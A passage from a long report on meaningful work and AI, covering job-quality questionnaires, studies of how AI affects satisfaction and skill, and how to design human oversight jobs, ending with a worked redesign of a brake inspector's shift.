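The last row matters because people will make large sacrifices for work they find meaningful. The zookeepers had given up income, status and time with their families. Mortimer also cites a study in which American workers would give up an average of 23% of their future lifetime earnings for work that was always meaningful. An unscrupulous employer could treat that as a reason to pay less. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, separate meaningful work, an ideal, from decent work, a minimum that includes fair pay and safe conditions. This distinction offers some protection because an employer that fails to provide the minimum can't make up for it with interesting tasks.

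### What the questionnaires ask

A company can use an existing questionnaire instead of writing its own. Researchers have tested several for reliability, mainly by checking whether people answer related questions consistently. A reliable questionnaire can still measure the wrong thing, so the company also has to look at what the questions are about.

Steger, Dik and Duffy designed the Work and Meaning Inventory, presented in *Measuring Meaningful Work*, to measure the worker's experience. It covers whether people find positive meaning in their work, whether work helps them make sense of their lives, and whether they feel it serves some greater good. People rate ten statements from 1 to 7, such as "I have found a meaningful career" and "I have discovered work that has a satisfying purpose". In the first tests, the answers were consistent with one another. But the contented picker would score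 high on the inventory, and so would anyone who had taken Mortimer's pill. Some statements also concern a whole career, so a recruiter's answers might hardly change in the months after new software arrived.

The Work Design Questionnaire covers the job itself, including its tasks, the knowledge they require, social contact and physical conditions. Morgeson and Humphrey (2006), in *The Work Design Questionnaire (WDQ)*, tested it on 540 people in 243 jobs and found excellent reliability. The University of Frankfurt's *International WDQ website* gives access to the items. A picker who loves the job can still truthfully report that it uses few skills, so adaptive preferences distort the answers less here. They may still have some effect, since a person used to having no freedom might rate a little of it highly.

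Hackman and Oldham checked answers of this kind by having supervisors and researchers rate the employees' jobs too. The researchers first watched each job for an hour or two. The typical correlation between employees' and observers' ratings was 0.65. This shows that employees were describing something real, but the agreement is too weak for a manager's ratings to replace theirs.

The Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire, or COPSOQ, covers working conditions and health more broadly. According to *Comparing perceived psychosocial working conditions of nurses and physicians*, its Danish developers wanted it to draw on theory without depending on any one theory, and to be usable in every industry. The medium-length version described in *Healthcare Services and Formal Caregiver's Psychosocial Risk Factors* has 85 questions on 31 subjects, including meaning of work, influence, chances to develop,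 recognition and job insecurity. People choose one of five answers, which researchers convert to a score between 0 and 100. *Entering the new normal* gives examples of the questions, such as how often colleagues help when needed.

COPSOQ is reliable overall, but it measures variety of work poorly, and variety is what the brake inspector lost when the cameras were installed. *Validation and benchmarks for the Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire (COPSOQ III)* tested the long version on a representative sample of Australian workers and found good reliability in 33 of the 38 scales. The scale for variation of work, which has only two questions, was unreliable in every major occupational group, and the researchers advise against using it in Australia in its present form. A company that uses COPSOQ to follow the effects of AI should probably take its questions about variety from another source.

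Swedish research also helps with the worry that the answers only reflect who happens to be cheerful. *Validation of the Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire Version III and Establishment of Benchmarks* used a random sample of 2,847 employees and another 1,818 people at 51 workplaces. Answers from people at the same workplace were similar enough to justify averaging them. The study also provides benchmarks, so a Swedish company can see whether its staff have less influence than people in similar occupations elsewhere.

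Averages are much less useful to an employer with four recruiters. One person's bad week could shift the average, and the head of recruitment could easily guess who gave which answer, so a promise of anonymity would offer little protection. Such an employer would do better to watch the work, look at the schedules and talk to the recruiters, perhaps through someone who isn't their manager.

### Is meaning any of an employer's business?

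Some people work for the money and find meaning in their children or a choir. They may reasonably resent an employer who asks whether the job gives their life a purpose, and even more so one who expects them to say yes. Michaelson, Pratt and colleagues (2014) found no real consensus among scholars on what obligation organisations have to provide meaningful work.

The best reply is that employers are responsible for the conditions that make meaningful work possible, not for whether people find their work meaningful. They already decide how to divide up tasks, how much freedom people have and which parts of a job to give to software. *Employers have a duty of beneficence to design for meaningful work* argues on this basis that employers who introduce AI should design for *opportunities* for meaningful work, and draws support from all three major ethical theories. People can decline these opportunities,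 so a recruiter who would rather not help define what makes a good candidate can leave that to a colleague.

Employers can also change these conditions, with some effect. Grant, Fried and Juillerat (2012) review experiments that connected fundraisers with people who benefited from the money they raised. In one, new callers connected in this way obtained twice as many pledges in their first week as a control group. The experiments measured performance, not meaning, and an employer could arrange such meetings purely to raise output. But the meetings still give callers true information about their work, which a slogan on a warehouse wall does not.

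The objection doesn't go away completely, because somebody has to choose which conditions count, and a list that includes skill and autonomy already reflects a view of what good work is. Hackman and Oldham's results offer some reassurance. Even among the quarter of employees with the least desire for personal growth, those in higher-scoring jobs tended to be more satisfied, although the relationship was weaker than for the quarter with the most desire for it.

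How much an employer owes is harder to settle. Bankins and Formosa hold that it has strong reasons to offer meaningful work, but that other considerations can outweigh them, such as efficiency or some workers' preference for more pay or free time. They think an employer needs especially large benefits to justify work that consists of minding a machine. The employer with the ranking software could therefore be asked to show that its recruiters use their judgement, find out how the people they hired turned out, and can challenge the ranking, or to explain what it gained by removing these features of the job. It should not have to show that recruiters love the job, because a recruiter with good conditions is entitled to work only for the salary.

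## What does AI do to the meaning and quality of people's work?

In studies from 2025 and 2026, people tended to like their work less when AI led and they only approved its output, and they reported more satisfaction when AI saved them time. The studies don't show that AI in general makes work better or worse.

The strength of these findings depends on how researchers got them. Some researchers ask people what they expect AI to do to their jobs, some ask people who already use AI what it has done, and some compare people who get AI with similar people who don't, or who get it in a different form. Only such comparisons can separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed at the same time, but researchers have used them mostly to measure output. As Ghosh and colleagues point out, researchers who study people working with AI tend to put performance ahead of experience.

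### Could AI take over the best parts of a job?

Many people hope that AI will do the dull tasks and leave them the interesting ones. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) checked whether the tasks AI could do are the dull ones. They asked 202 American workers to rate computer-based tasks from their own occupations on 33 questions, such as whether a task is mere bureaucracy, leaves them free to decide how to do it, or helps them build relationships. This produced ratings for 171 tasks that at least three people knew well. The researchers then had the language model GPT-4o rate 10,131 tasks as if it were a worker in each occupation.

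The researchers compared these ratings with each task's exposure to AI. A task is exposed if current or near-term AI could plausibly do it or greatly speed it up. They estimated exposure from patents. Exposed tasks scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom, while less exposed tasks scored higher for emotional awareness, meeting people in person, building relationships and social connection.

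The creative and enjoyable tasks most exposed to AI are concentrated in the arts, architecture and engineering, computing and mathematics, and the sciences. Examples include an art director's basic layouts and an actuary's probability tables for natural disasters. The tasks that AI is less likely to affect, such as counselling students, are concentrated in social services, education, healthcare and sales. In office support and production, the exposed tasks scored much lower for creativity, happiness and freedom, so AI may well take over mostly dull work there.

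The overall differences are small, though they were often larger within a sector. Ranjit and colleagues counted any difference above 0.1 points on a five-point scale as meaningful. When they repeated the analysis with human ratings alone, leaving out GPT-4o's, the difference for creativity did not hold up, but the other six did, including those for happiness and freedom. Adding GPT-4o's ratings to the workers' raised the agreement between raters from 0.63 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect. But adding the same ratings in shuffled order produced almost three-quarters of that gain, so GPT-4o's ratings hold less information about the tasks than the increase suggests.

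A job's exposure to AI also doesn't determine what happens to it. An art director might stop doing layouts because AI does them, or use AI to try ten layouts instead of two. A company can use the exposure results to identify which tasks it should ask staff about before automating anything.

### What people expect

Ghosh and colleagues interviewed eight IT workers, eight doctors and eight restaurant and bar workers about working with an AI they imagined themselves. Only three of the 24 expected it to take the meaning out of their work. Three of the restaurant and bar workers thought their jobs would stay boring with or without AI.

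Other expectations differed by occupation. Five of the IT workers and five of the doctors expected shorter hours, but six of the service workers expected no change, since customers would still arrive when they liked. IT workers and doctors worried that other people would assume AI did most of their work, while service workers thought working with AI would raise their status. Three doctors expected hospitals to pay for the AI by cutting salaries.

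These interviews took place in early 2024, when only two of the service workers had tried ChatGPT. The interviews are good evidence of what people hoped and feared at the time, but weak evidence of what AI has done since.

In a later experiment, people judged a specific AI system. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *The New Social Image*, showed 50 people four videos of a team meeting about everyday matters such as holiday plans. The AI system, called TAI, was actually a Bluetooth speaker in a decorated pot in front of the team leader. TAI gave either good or poor suggestions, and either waited to be asked or kept interrupting. Half of the participants, who supervised people in their real jobs, answered as the team leader, and the other half answered as team members.

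The participants rated the leader's job from 1 to 5 on the five characteristics in Hackman and Oldham's model. The table averages the two halves.

| Feature of the leader's job | Poor AI that waits | Poor AI that interrupts | Good AI that waits | Good AI that interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Skill variety | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Doing a whole task | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
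| Significance of the task | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Feedback | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The leader's job got much worse only when the AI was proactive and made good suggestions. A proactive AI with poor suggestions was annoying, but the leader could correct it and still look in charge. When its suggestions were good, participants thought the leader had become "TAI's assistant" and that the meeting could have gone ahead without him.

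On average, participants rated the job as more meaningful when TAI was less competent. This isn't a reason for employers to buy worse software. With the good AI that waited, the leader lost little on any of the five features, and participants had the most confidence in the leader's abilities. Those who answered as the leader also found the poor AI frustrating, and one called using it "a waste of time".

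The videos also partly support the IT workers' and doctors' worry about their image. Participants who answered as the leader liked having a good AI, while those who answered as team members felt less positive about the leader's situation. One of them said the leader didn't seem to have many ideas of his own.

However, the participants were judging a stranger's meeting from a video. Part of the effect may come from the interruptions rather than AI, since being upstaged in front of one's team is unpleasant whoever does it. The participants also couldn't get used to TAI or change its settings, as a real team leader probably would within a week.

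### What people who use AI report

Reports from users are more favourable. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) surveyed a representative sample of 5,512 Korean workers in mid-2025. Just over half had used generative AI for work. Those who had used it in the previous week said it reduced their working time by 3.8% on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half of them saved little or no time, while a small group saved more than 20%.

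The saved time didn't reliably turn into more work. The correlation between the time people saved and the change in their output was practically zero (0.008). Some of the saved time went to breaks and other leisure, which took up 1.3 percentage points more of users' time at work.

People who saved more time with AI said it had improved their job satisfaction more. On a scale from −5 to +5, saving 10% of working time was associated with an extra 0.39 points of satisfaction, even after allowing for changes in output, while producing 10% more was associated with only 0.07 points. The average saving was 3.8%, which would correspond to a small gain of about 0.15 points. The share of time spent on fulfilling tasks rose in some occupations and fell in others. Suh and Oh found that relatively few workers were clearly better off in both time and tasks.

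Early surveys like this can be misleading, partly because the first people to use a new tool are often unusual. In the Korean survey, more motivated workers were more likely to use AI. If only keen recruiters start using a new tool, they will probably be happier than the non-users even if the tool has no effect.

Suh and Oh avoid part of this problem by asking users how AI had changed their own satisfaction. But users then have to guess how satisfied they would be without it. Someone who has just had a pay rise or enjoys trying new software may overestimate how much AI has helped, while someone afraid of losing their job may underestimate it.

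A survey can also come too early to show AI's lasting effects. More than a third of the Korean users said their output had fallen, but 40% of this group said they weren't used to AI yet, so their experience may improve with practice. The extra breaks may not last, because an employer that notices the spare time can raise its targets. One IT worker whom Ghosh and colleagues interviewed expected this to happen, with new tasks filling the same hours as before.

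Surveys of people in work leave out anyone who didn't get a job. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the evidence on employment, reports that American companies that adopted AI reduced their hiring of people aged 22 to 25 by 13%. In Denmark, the effects on employment and pay were below 1%. If AI improves the jobs of experienced staff and removes some jobs for beginners, a survey of current employees will record only the improvement.

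### What changes when there is a comparison group

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that AI raised productivity by 15% to 30% in real workplaces and by 20% to 60% in more controlled experiments. But over 70% of the experiments they reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks, while much of the work in many professional jobs is ambiguous and depends on colleagues. We also can't infer from a productivity gain whether the job got better, since people may process more cases when the work gets easier or when they are under more pressure.

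*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Staff with a generative AI assistant served customers faster and received higher ratings from them, but customers were just as likely to come back with the problem unsolved. Service quality fell among the best performers, apparently because the assistant disrupted their way of working. A company that looked only at average ratings would have missed this decline. The experiment doesn't establish how the staff felt about their jobs.

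The most direct evidence on autonomy comes from software development. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, developers who adopt AI spend less time on coordination and project management and more on core technical work such as writing code, which makes their work more autonomous. But people also get to know their colleagues through coordination, so more autonomy may come with weaker ties. These changes appeared in open-source projects, where people can reorganise their work quickly. Traditional companies often changed little about how they organised work, even when individuals became more productive.

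The most useful experiment on satisfaction compares ways of dividing work between a person and an AI. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on the next. For the second story, they randomly assigned each student to one of three arrangements. Some students only confirmed or rejected what the AI produced, from the first idea to the final edit. Others came up with the idea and outline before the AI drafted and edited the story. The rest worked with the AI at every stage.

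All three groups took about the same time. The students who could only confirm or reject were the least satisfied with the process and with the AI's help. They rated their flexibility at 5.1 out of 7 when writing alone and 4.3 with AI, with no comparable fall in the other groups. One student felt "super removed from the content of the story". The quality of the confirm-or-reject group's stories also fell by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, relative to the change in the group that worked with the AI throughout.

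The groups did not differ by a statistically significant amount in how much their sense of flexibility had changed since the first day. The researchers also made the arrangements deliberately strict, for instance by telling the confirming group not to contribute any ideas. The students were writing stories, which most people want to do themselves more than they want to, say, sort invoices themselves. Current models write far better than ChatGPT 3.5, so the difference in quality may have shrunk. Hosanagar and Ahn expect the difference in satisfaction to last longer, because it comes from people's wish to have a say in what they make. The TAI videos suggest that the difference in satisfaction could even grow as AI improves, since the good suggestions were the ones that made the leader unnecessary.

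A much-discussed 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers on AI and the work of materials scientists should be left out of this debate because MIT disowned it in 2025.

### What happens when the AI goes away

AI may also affect how willing people are to make an effort on their own afterwards. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 1,222 people, two with fractions and one with reading comprehension. In the first, some participants could ask GPT-5 for help with 12 problems. They then lost access without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People who had used AI solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, while those who never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%. Nobody lost money for a wrong answer, so people who skipped a problem probably didn't want to try.

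In this experiment, the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Someone who couldn't do fractions could pass this test by copying the AI's answers, so the AI group may have kept more of its weaker members. For the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before the AI became available, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six.

| Second experiment, after the AI had gone | Problems solved | Problems skipped |
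|---|---|---|
| People who never had AI | 77% | 7% |
| Everyone who had AI | 71% | 10% |
| – those who mainly asked for answers | 65% | 13% |
| – those who asked for hints or explanations | 76% | 5% |
| – those who didn't use it | 89% | 7% |

The difference in problems solved was still statistically significant, but the difference in problems skipped was not. So there is stronger evidence that AI makes people worse at working alone immediately afterwards than that it makes them give up.

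The last three rows suggest that the harm comes from asking the AI for answers rather than hints. But participants chose how to use the AI, so these groups may have differed in other ways. People who had AI and ignored it did better than people who never had it, and an unused chatbot can hardly explain that. Those who ignored it were probably more determined or better at fractions, even though the groups' scores in the first test did not differ significantly.

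Solving fractions on a research website for a few dollars is also very different from doing a job. An employee usually cares more about the result and has months, rather than 15 minutes, to develop good or bad habits. The experiments give an employer a reason to test how well its staff work when the software is unavailable, but it can't use them to predict what it will find.

### Which ways of using AI go with better jobs?

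The clearest difference is between AI that takes the lead and AI that people can direct. It appeared in two experiments with different weaknesses, one in which people judged videos and one in which students did the work themselves. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites further research in which employees found their work more meaningful when they took part in decisions and remained accountable for the outcome. The imaginary employer could therefore let its recruiters decide when to consult the ranking software. If the recruiters instead receive a finished ranking to approve every morning, they are in much the same position as the students who could only confirm or reject.

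It also matters who benefits from the time saved. At the Korean average, AI would save the employer's four recruiters about five hours a week between them. The employer could use that time to cover most of its shortfall in reading rejected applications, let the recruiters keep some of it, or give them more posts to fill. The Korean results suggest that recruiters would be more satisfied if they got some of the time back than if they only produced more.

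Giving AI the easiest tasks may not improve a job. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study of a customer service department where AI took over the simple requests. Employees found more meaning in the emotional support that remained part of their job, but the work felt psychologically heavy without easy tasks that let them catch their breath. A recruiter might have the same problem if AI books the interview rooms and leaves them with difficult rejections all day.

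Rigid software is another likely cause of worse jobs. Ranjit and colleagues also asked 197 developers how they would design AI for the same tasks. Workers wanted it to be straightforward, tolerant and practical, while developers emphasized politeness, strictness and imagination more. The disagreement about strictness was largest in social services and education, where exceptions are common. A teacher may have a good reason to accept late coursework, for example, but strict software makes that harder. Many of these developers had general software or IT jobs and hadn't built the tools the workers used, so the survey shows a difference in outlook, not a fault in any particular product.

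Research on how AI affects monitoring and work pace contains more argument than measurement. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a literature review, suggests that people who can decide how to use AI may reorganise their work to make it more meaningful. It also warns that AI may intensify work through higher expectations, closer monitoring and constant comparison with what AI can produce. These risks are plausible, especially since software that assists people can usually also record what they do. But the review presents them as possibilities, and it is still unclear how common they are.

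A company with several offices could measure how AI software affects its employees' work fairly cheaply. It could choose at random which offices get the software first, give staff in every office the same questionnaire about autonomy, pace and skill before and after that first rollout, and compare the changes. The offices that get the software later would provide the comparison group that most surveys lack. The company should also repeat the questionnaire after it next revises its targets, because the new targets may take up some of the time the software saved.

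## Can overseeing AI be a good job?

Overseeing AI is becoming part of many jobs, including jobs that people chose because they liked doing the work themselves. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) had already described this difficulty in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to a human operator, who also had to watch the automatic system and take over if it failed.

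People are bad at watching for rare failures. Even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm helps, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some plants made operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over is hard because skills fade without use. An experienced operator can adjust a process with a few smooth moves, but after a long period of only watching, they may keep overshooting like a beginner. Yet a takeover usually takes more skill than normal operation, because something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since they give people the least practice.

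She called the resulting job "very boring but very responsible". At one plant, managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

AI agents seem to cause the same lapses of attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people worked with an agent whose output sometimes contained a hidden defect. They fixed 12 of 24 defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when it had done one task correctly since that failure. The samples are small, but a single success may be enough to make people relax.

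### Twelve people and an AI grader

The co-design study by Faas and colleagues shows how oversight feels to people who know the work well. They recruited four groups of three people with grading experience, two groups from computer science and two from psychology. Each participant had 20 minutes to check the marks an AI system had given to 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

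Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They found this ineffective and frustrating, and some felt bored or useless. Bainbridge had mentioned an experiment with the same problem, in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made every decision and then had to check the computer.

Some ways of working felt better than others. One participant looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed and had a more positive experience than the rest of the group. Another concentrated on answers with full marks. This seemed efficient, but it meant only taking points away, and the participant felt bad about it.

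In the discussions afterwards, participants said they needed to know their role, understand what the AI could do and how it decided, contribute something meaningful, and exchange ideas with other overseers and with the AI. They then designed interfaces on paper. Faas and colleagues matched these four needs and the designs to the five parts of the SMART model of work design, and derived twelve considerations for designers.

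| Part of SMART | What designers should consider | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Varied skills; a meaningful contribution | A separate area for borderline cases, so that nobody fails unfairly |
| Mastery | Understanding the AI; understanding one's role; feedback | A button to change a grade, but none to accept it |
| Autonomous | Choice of when to work; choice of how | Sorting tools for choosing which answers to check |
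| Relational | Ties to other overseers, to the people affected, and to the AI | A "Board of Shame" for sharing odd or funny answers |
| Tolerable | A manageable load; a clear split between the person's tasks and the AI's | Asking the AI to re-evaluate an answer instead of regrading it |

Leaving out the "accept" button is the cleverest of these ideas. A button beside every answer implies that the overseer must decide on each one, which is how participants had slipped back into grading. Without the button, they could look for places where the AI was likely to be wrong.

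The considerations can conflict. An overseer who feels close to the students may feel obliged to check all of them, and an AI that resembles a friendly colleague may be harder to contradict. The workshops didn't test whether the paper designs helped anyone catch more errors.

### Three months of real oversight

A later study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), followed eight overseers for three months in their ordinary jobs as tutors on a university statistics course. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor reviewed at least five anonymised conversations between students and an AI learning assistant every week, and gave feedback on how the assistant should have behaved.

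The tutors mostly had enough freedom and found the workload bearable, perhaps because five conversations a week isn't many. They disliked the repetition and the lack of contact with students and other tutors. They also couldn't see whether their feedback changed anything.

The researchers then changed the interface. A filter let tutors choose which conversations to focus on and made the work more stimulating, and a feature for sharing conversations gave them a sense of community. But the tutors still doubted that their feedback mattered. They had some reason to, since the lecturer wanted to check its quality first and used it to update the assistant only once. Faas and colleagues conclude that better software cannot fix this if the overseer's corrections don't reach the system. A study of eight tutors on one course can't show how common the problem is, but a company can check for it by asking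 what happened to the last correction an overseer made.

### Do people lose the skill they need?

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that points out possible growths, but continued to do some examinations without it. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues that compared examinations done without AI before and after the centres introduced the system. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a drop of about a fifth. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

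According to Scientific American, the researchers think that continuous exposure to such tools can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused". Other explanations are possible. The patients differed somewhat before and after, though the researchers adjusted for several differences. The researchers also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

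A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% afterwards. Neither before-and-after difference was statistically significant.

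Both results may be right. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would reassure a hospital worried about its doctors' long-term abilities. It would be less reassuring to a hospital that relies on doctors to notice what the AI misses, because overseers have to judge for themselves while the AI is in use.

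The evidence is still limited. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats the Polish finding as an early signal that doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is. The finding also doesn't justify removing the AI. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. A hospital that uses AI should still give its doctors regular practice without it and measure how well they do.

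### Too little to do, or too much

Bainbridge's operators had too little to do, but many people who supervise AI tools in 2026 have too much. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, reports on a survey of 1,488 full-time American workers by researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside. People whose AI work needed a lot of oversight spent 14% more mental effort, felt 12% more mental fatigue and had 19% more information overload. Some described a "fog" or "buzzing" that made them step away from the computer.

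Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that only 14% of AI users had this kind of exhaustion. The risk was highest among people who used several tools or oversaw several agents. These people were often the keenest early adopters, who may work too hard with or without AI, so the survey can't show that oversight caused the exhaustion. Among those who reported it, 34% intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of the others. Exhaustion was lower where managers provided training and support.

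Checking AI output is tiring. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) describes software engineers making more small decisions per task, constantly switching between instructing the AI and reviewing its output, and comparing alternatives that all look correct. With agents, the person who approves each step also has to remember the overall plan, what the agent has already done and what could go wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that current interfaces aren't designed to support this much mental work.

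The worry can continue after work. *When AI works, employees worry* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) surveyed 642 people in two rounds seven weeks apart. All of them worked partly from home and used AI at least weekly. Those who depended more on delegating work to AI worried more in their free time about the AI's progress and errors. People who worried more also brooded more about work, found it harder to switch off and recovered less well. The survey can't rule out that anxious people worry about everything, including AI.

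An employer should find out whether its overseers have too much work or too little before choosing a remedy. Cutting the caseload helps a reviewer who makes hundreds of decisions a day, but it makes things worse for someone who monitors a screen where little happens.

### Who takes the blame

Responsibility is easier to bear when it comes with control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish calls an overseer a "moral crumple zone" when the blame they absorb protects the technology and the organisation instead. Because the overseer was the last person involved in the decision, an investigation can easily stop with them, even if they had a misleading display and a few seconds to act. Gaube and colleagues, like Green, warn that such arrangements create an illusion of human control.

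Overseers may accept this responsibility voluntarily. One grader in the co-design study felt that a person had to answer for each grade, because "we can't say it is the AI". Some participants were willing to finish the checking in their free time.

Fear of blame can also make oversight worse. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist who commented on the Polish study for the Science Media Centre, notes that an expert who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision, so agreeing may seem less risky. Suppose a recruiter thinks the ranking software has probably made a mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the software is wrong, *a* the blame for wrongly agreeing with it and *b* the blame for wrongly overriding it. The expected blame is *pa* for agreeing and (1 − *p*)*b* for overriding, so a recruiter who only wants to avoid blame will override when

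*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*)

If wrongly overriding a rejection and wrongly letting one stand bring equal blame, the recruiter overrides whenever the software is more likely wrong than right. But the company sees how a bad hire performs and never learns how a rejected applicant would have done, so a wrong override is easier to blame on the recruiter. If it brings five times as much blame, the recruiter will override only when at least 83% sure the software is wrong, and an applicant whose rejection is 70% likely to be a mistake stays rejected.

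In *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) argues that workplaces penalise the person who overrides the system. This is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how often that happens. A company could check whether it does this by comparing how it treated the last few people who wrongly overrode its system with how it treated those who wrongly agreed with it.

### Where good oversight and good work part ways

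Much of what helps an overseer catch errors also makes the job better. Authority to stop a bad decision gives the overseer real power and some freedom at work. Feedback improves judgement, and the statistics tutors would have learned from it whether they were achieving anything. Practice preserves the skill that oversight needs and that many people enjoy using. Having enough time improves accuracy and reduces strain, particularly if the overseer also has some control over the work. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review of research on AI at work, notes that demanding jobs with little control are especially likely to cause psychological and physical strain.

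The two aims conflict when a company responds to every error by adding another check. Each check may be sensible, but together they can fill the day with approvals, and people look for ways to avoid doing them. McClune cites a report by 404 Media that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

Removing dull checks can make oversight worse. If the graders read only the answers of students who had narrowly failed, their work would be more interesting, but they would miss a wrong answer that the AI had given full marks. People also learn from routine cases what normal looks like, which gives them something to compare unusual cases with. Bainbridge describes operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

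Still, a company may lose less than it expects by dropping routine approvals. The study of the tutors draws on work by Kevin Baum and Johann Laux, who distinguish between a person whose approval is a required step in a process and one who stands outside the process and can correct it. In their view, someone who routinely approves everything provides no oversight. If so, replacing 1,000 such approvals with a careful reading of 100 random cases would improve both the oversight and the job. But an employer can't do this if it has promised every rejected applicant a proper reading.

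### Redesigning the inspector's job

The brake inspector's job became much duller when cameras took over detecting faults and left the inspector to confirm or reject the parts they flagged. More seriously, the inspector never sees the parts that the cameras pass, and so can correct a false alarm but can't catch a faulty brake that the cameras missed.

Suppose the camera flags 400 parts per shift and each takes a minute to review. The inspector works 420 minutes, excluding breaks, and a colleague spends the same time setting up the machines. In the redesigned job, they share both tasks and take on two new ones.

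| Minutes per shift, both people together | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing flagged parts | 400 | 400 |
| Setting up machines | 420 | 420 |
| Inspecting parts without the camera | 0 | 120 |
| Tracing faults and correcting the camera | 0 | 60 |
| Time needed | 820 | 1,000 |
| Time available | 840 | 840 |

The factory is 160 minutes short each shift, so it has to pay for extra hours or save time somewhere.

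A caseload limit comes first, because nothing else works if people are rushing. Each person reviews at most 200 flagged parts per shift, in half-hour blocks. Anthropic's testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as the number of requests grew, and the same may happen to people reviewing brake parts. Bainbridge's half-hour limit applies to watching for rare events, so people who handle a steady flow of parts may manage longer blocks, and the factory should adjust the length based on their results. The caseload limit only works if the parts beyond it are handled safely. When a bad batch produces 600 flags, the factory has to hold the last 200 parts until somebody has time to review them, and some deliveries will be late.

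The two colleagues swap tasks between blocks. Rotation restores some of the variety the inspector lost, and people who set up the machines learn what causes the faults they later see. Each needs training in the other's work, which takes time and may lead to more mistakes at first. Rotation also creates a conflict of interest because people dislike finding faults in their own work, so each person should review parts from machines the other set up.

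Both inspectors spend an hour of each shift checking parts without seeing the camera's result. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift to preserve skill, and the Polish study, though limited, somewhat supports this. If the parts are drawn at random from those the camera has passed, this hour is also the inspectors' only chance to catch faults it missed. At two minutes per part, they check 60 between them each shift. If one in 1,000 passed parts is faulty, they will find one about every 17 shifts, which is too rare to keep them alert or teach them much.

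The factory should therefore mix in some known faulty parts, and tell the inspectors at the end of the hour which ones they found. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures to keep operators attentive, because they would stop trusting it. That shouldn't happen here if the inspectors know that the planted parts come from a store cupboard and aren't the camera's mistakes. Unaided inspection takes the most time of the measures, at 120 minutes per shift. A planted brake could also end up in a car, so somebody has to count the planted parts back in.

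Each inspector spends another half hour tracing faults to their source and recording the camera's errors, such as flagging oil smears as cracks. An engineer then has to tell them what changed, or why nothing did. The statistics tutors lacked this kind of answer, and the new filter and sharing tools did not make up for it. Bainbridge also cites a preliminary study in which operators of more controllable processes had less stress and a greater feeling of achievement. This arrangement takes up the engineer's time and requires new tests after every adjustment. If the adjustments reduced the flags from 400 to 240 per shift, they would save the missing 160 minutes. But inspectors benefit from fewer flags, and a less sensitive camera may let more faulty brakes through. The engineer should therefore make the final decision, after testing the new settings on parts with known faults.

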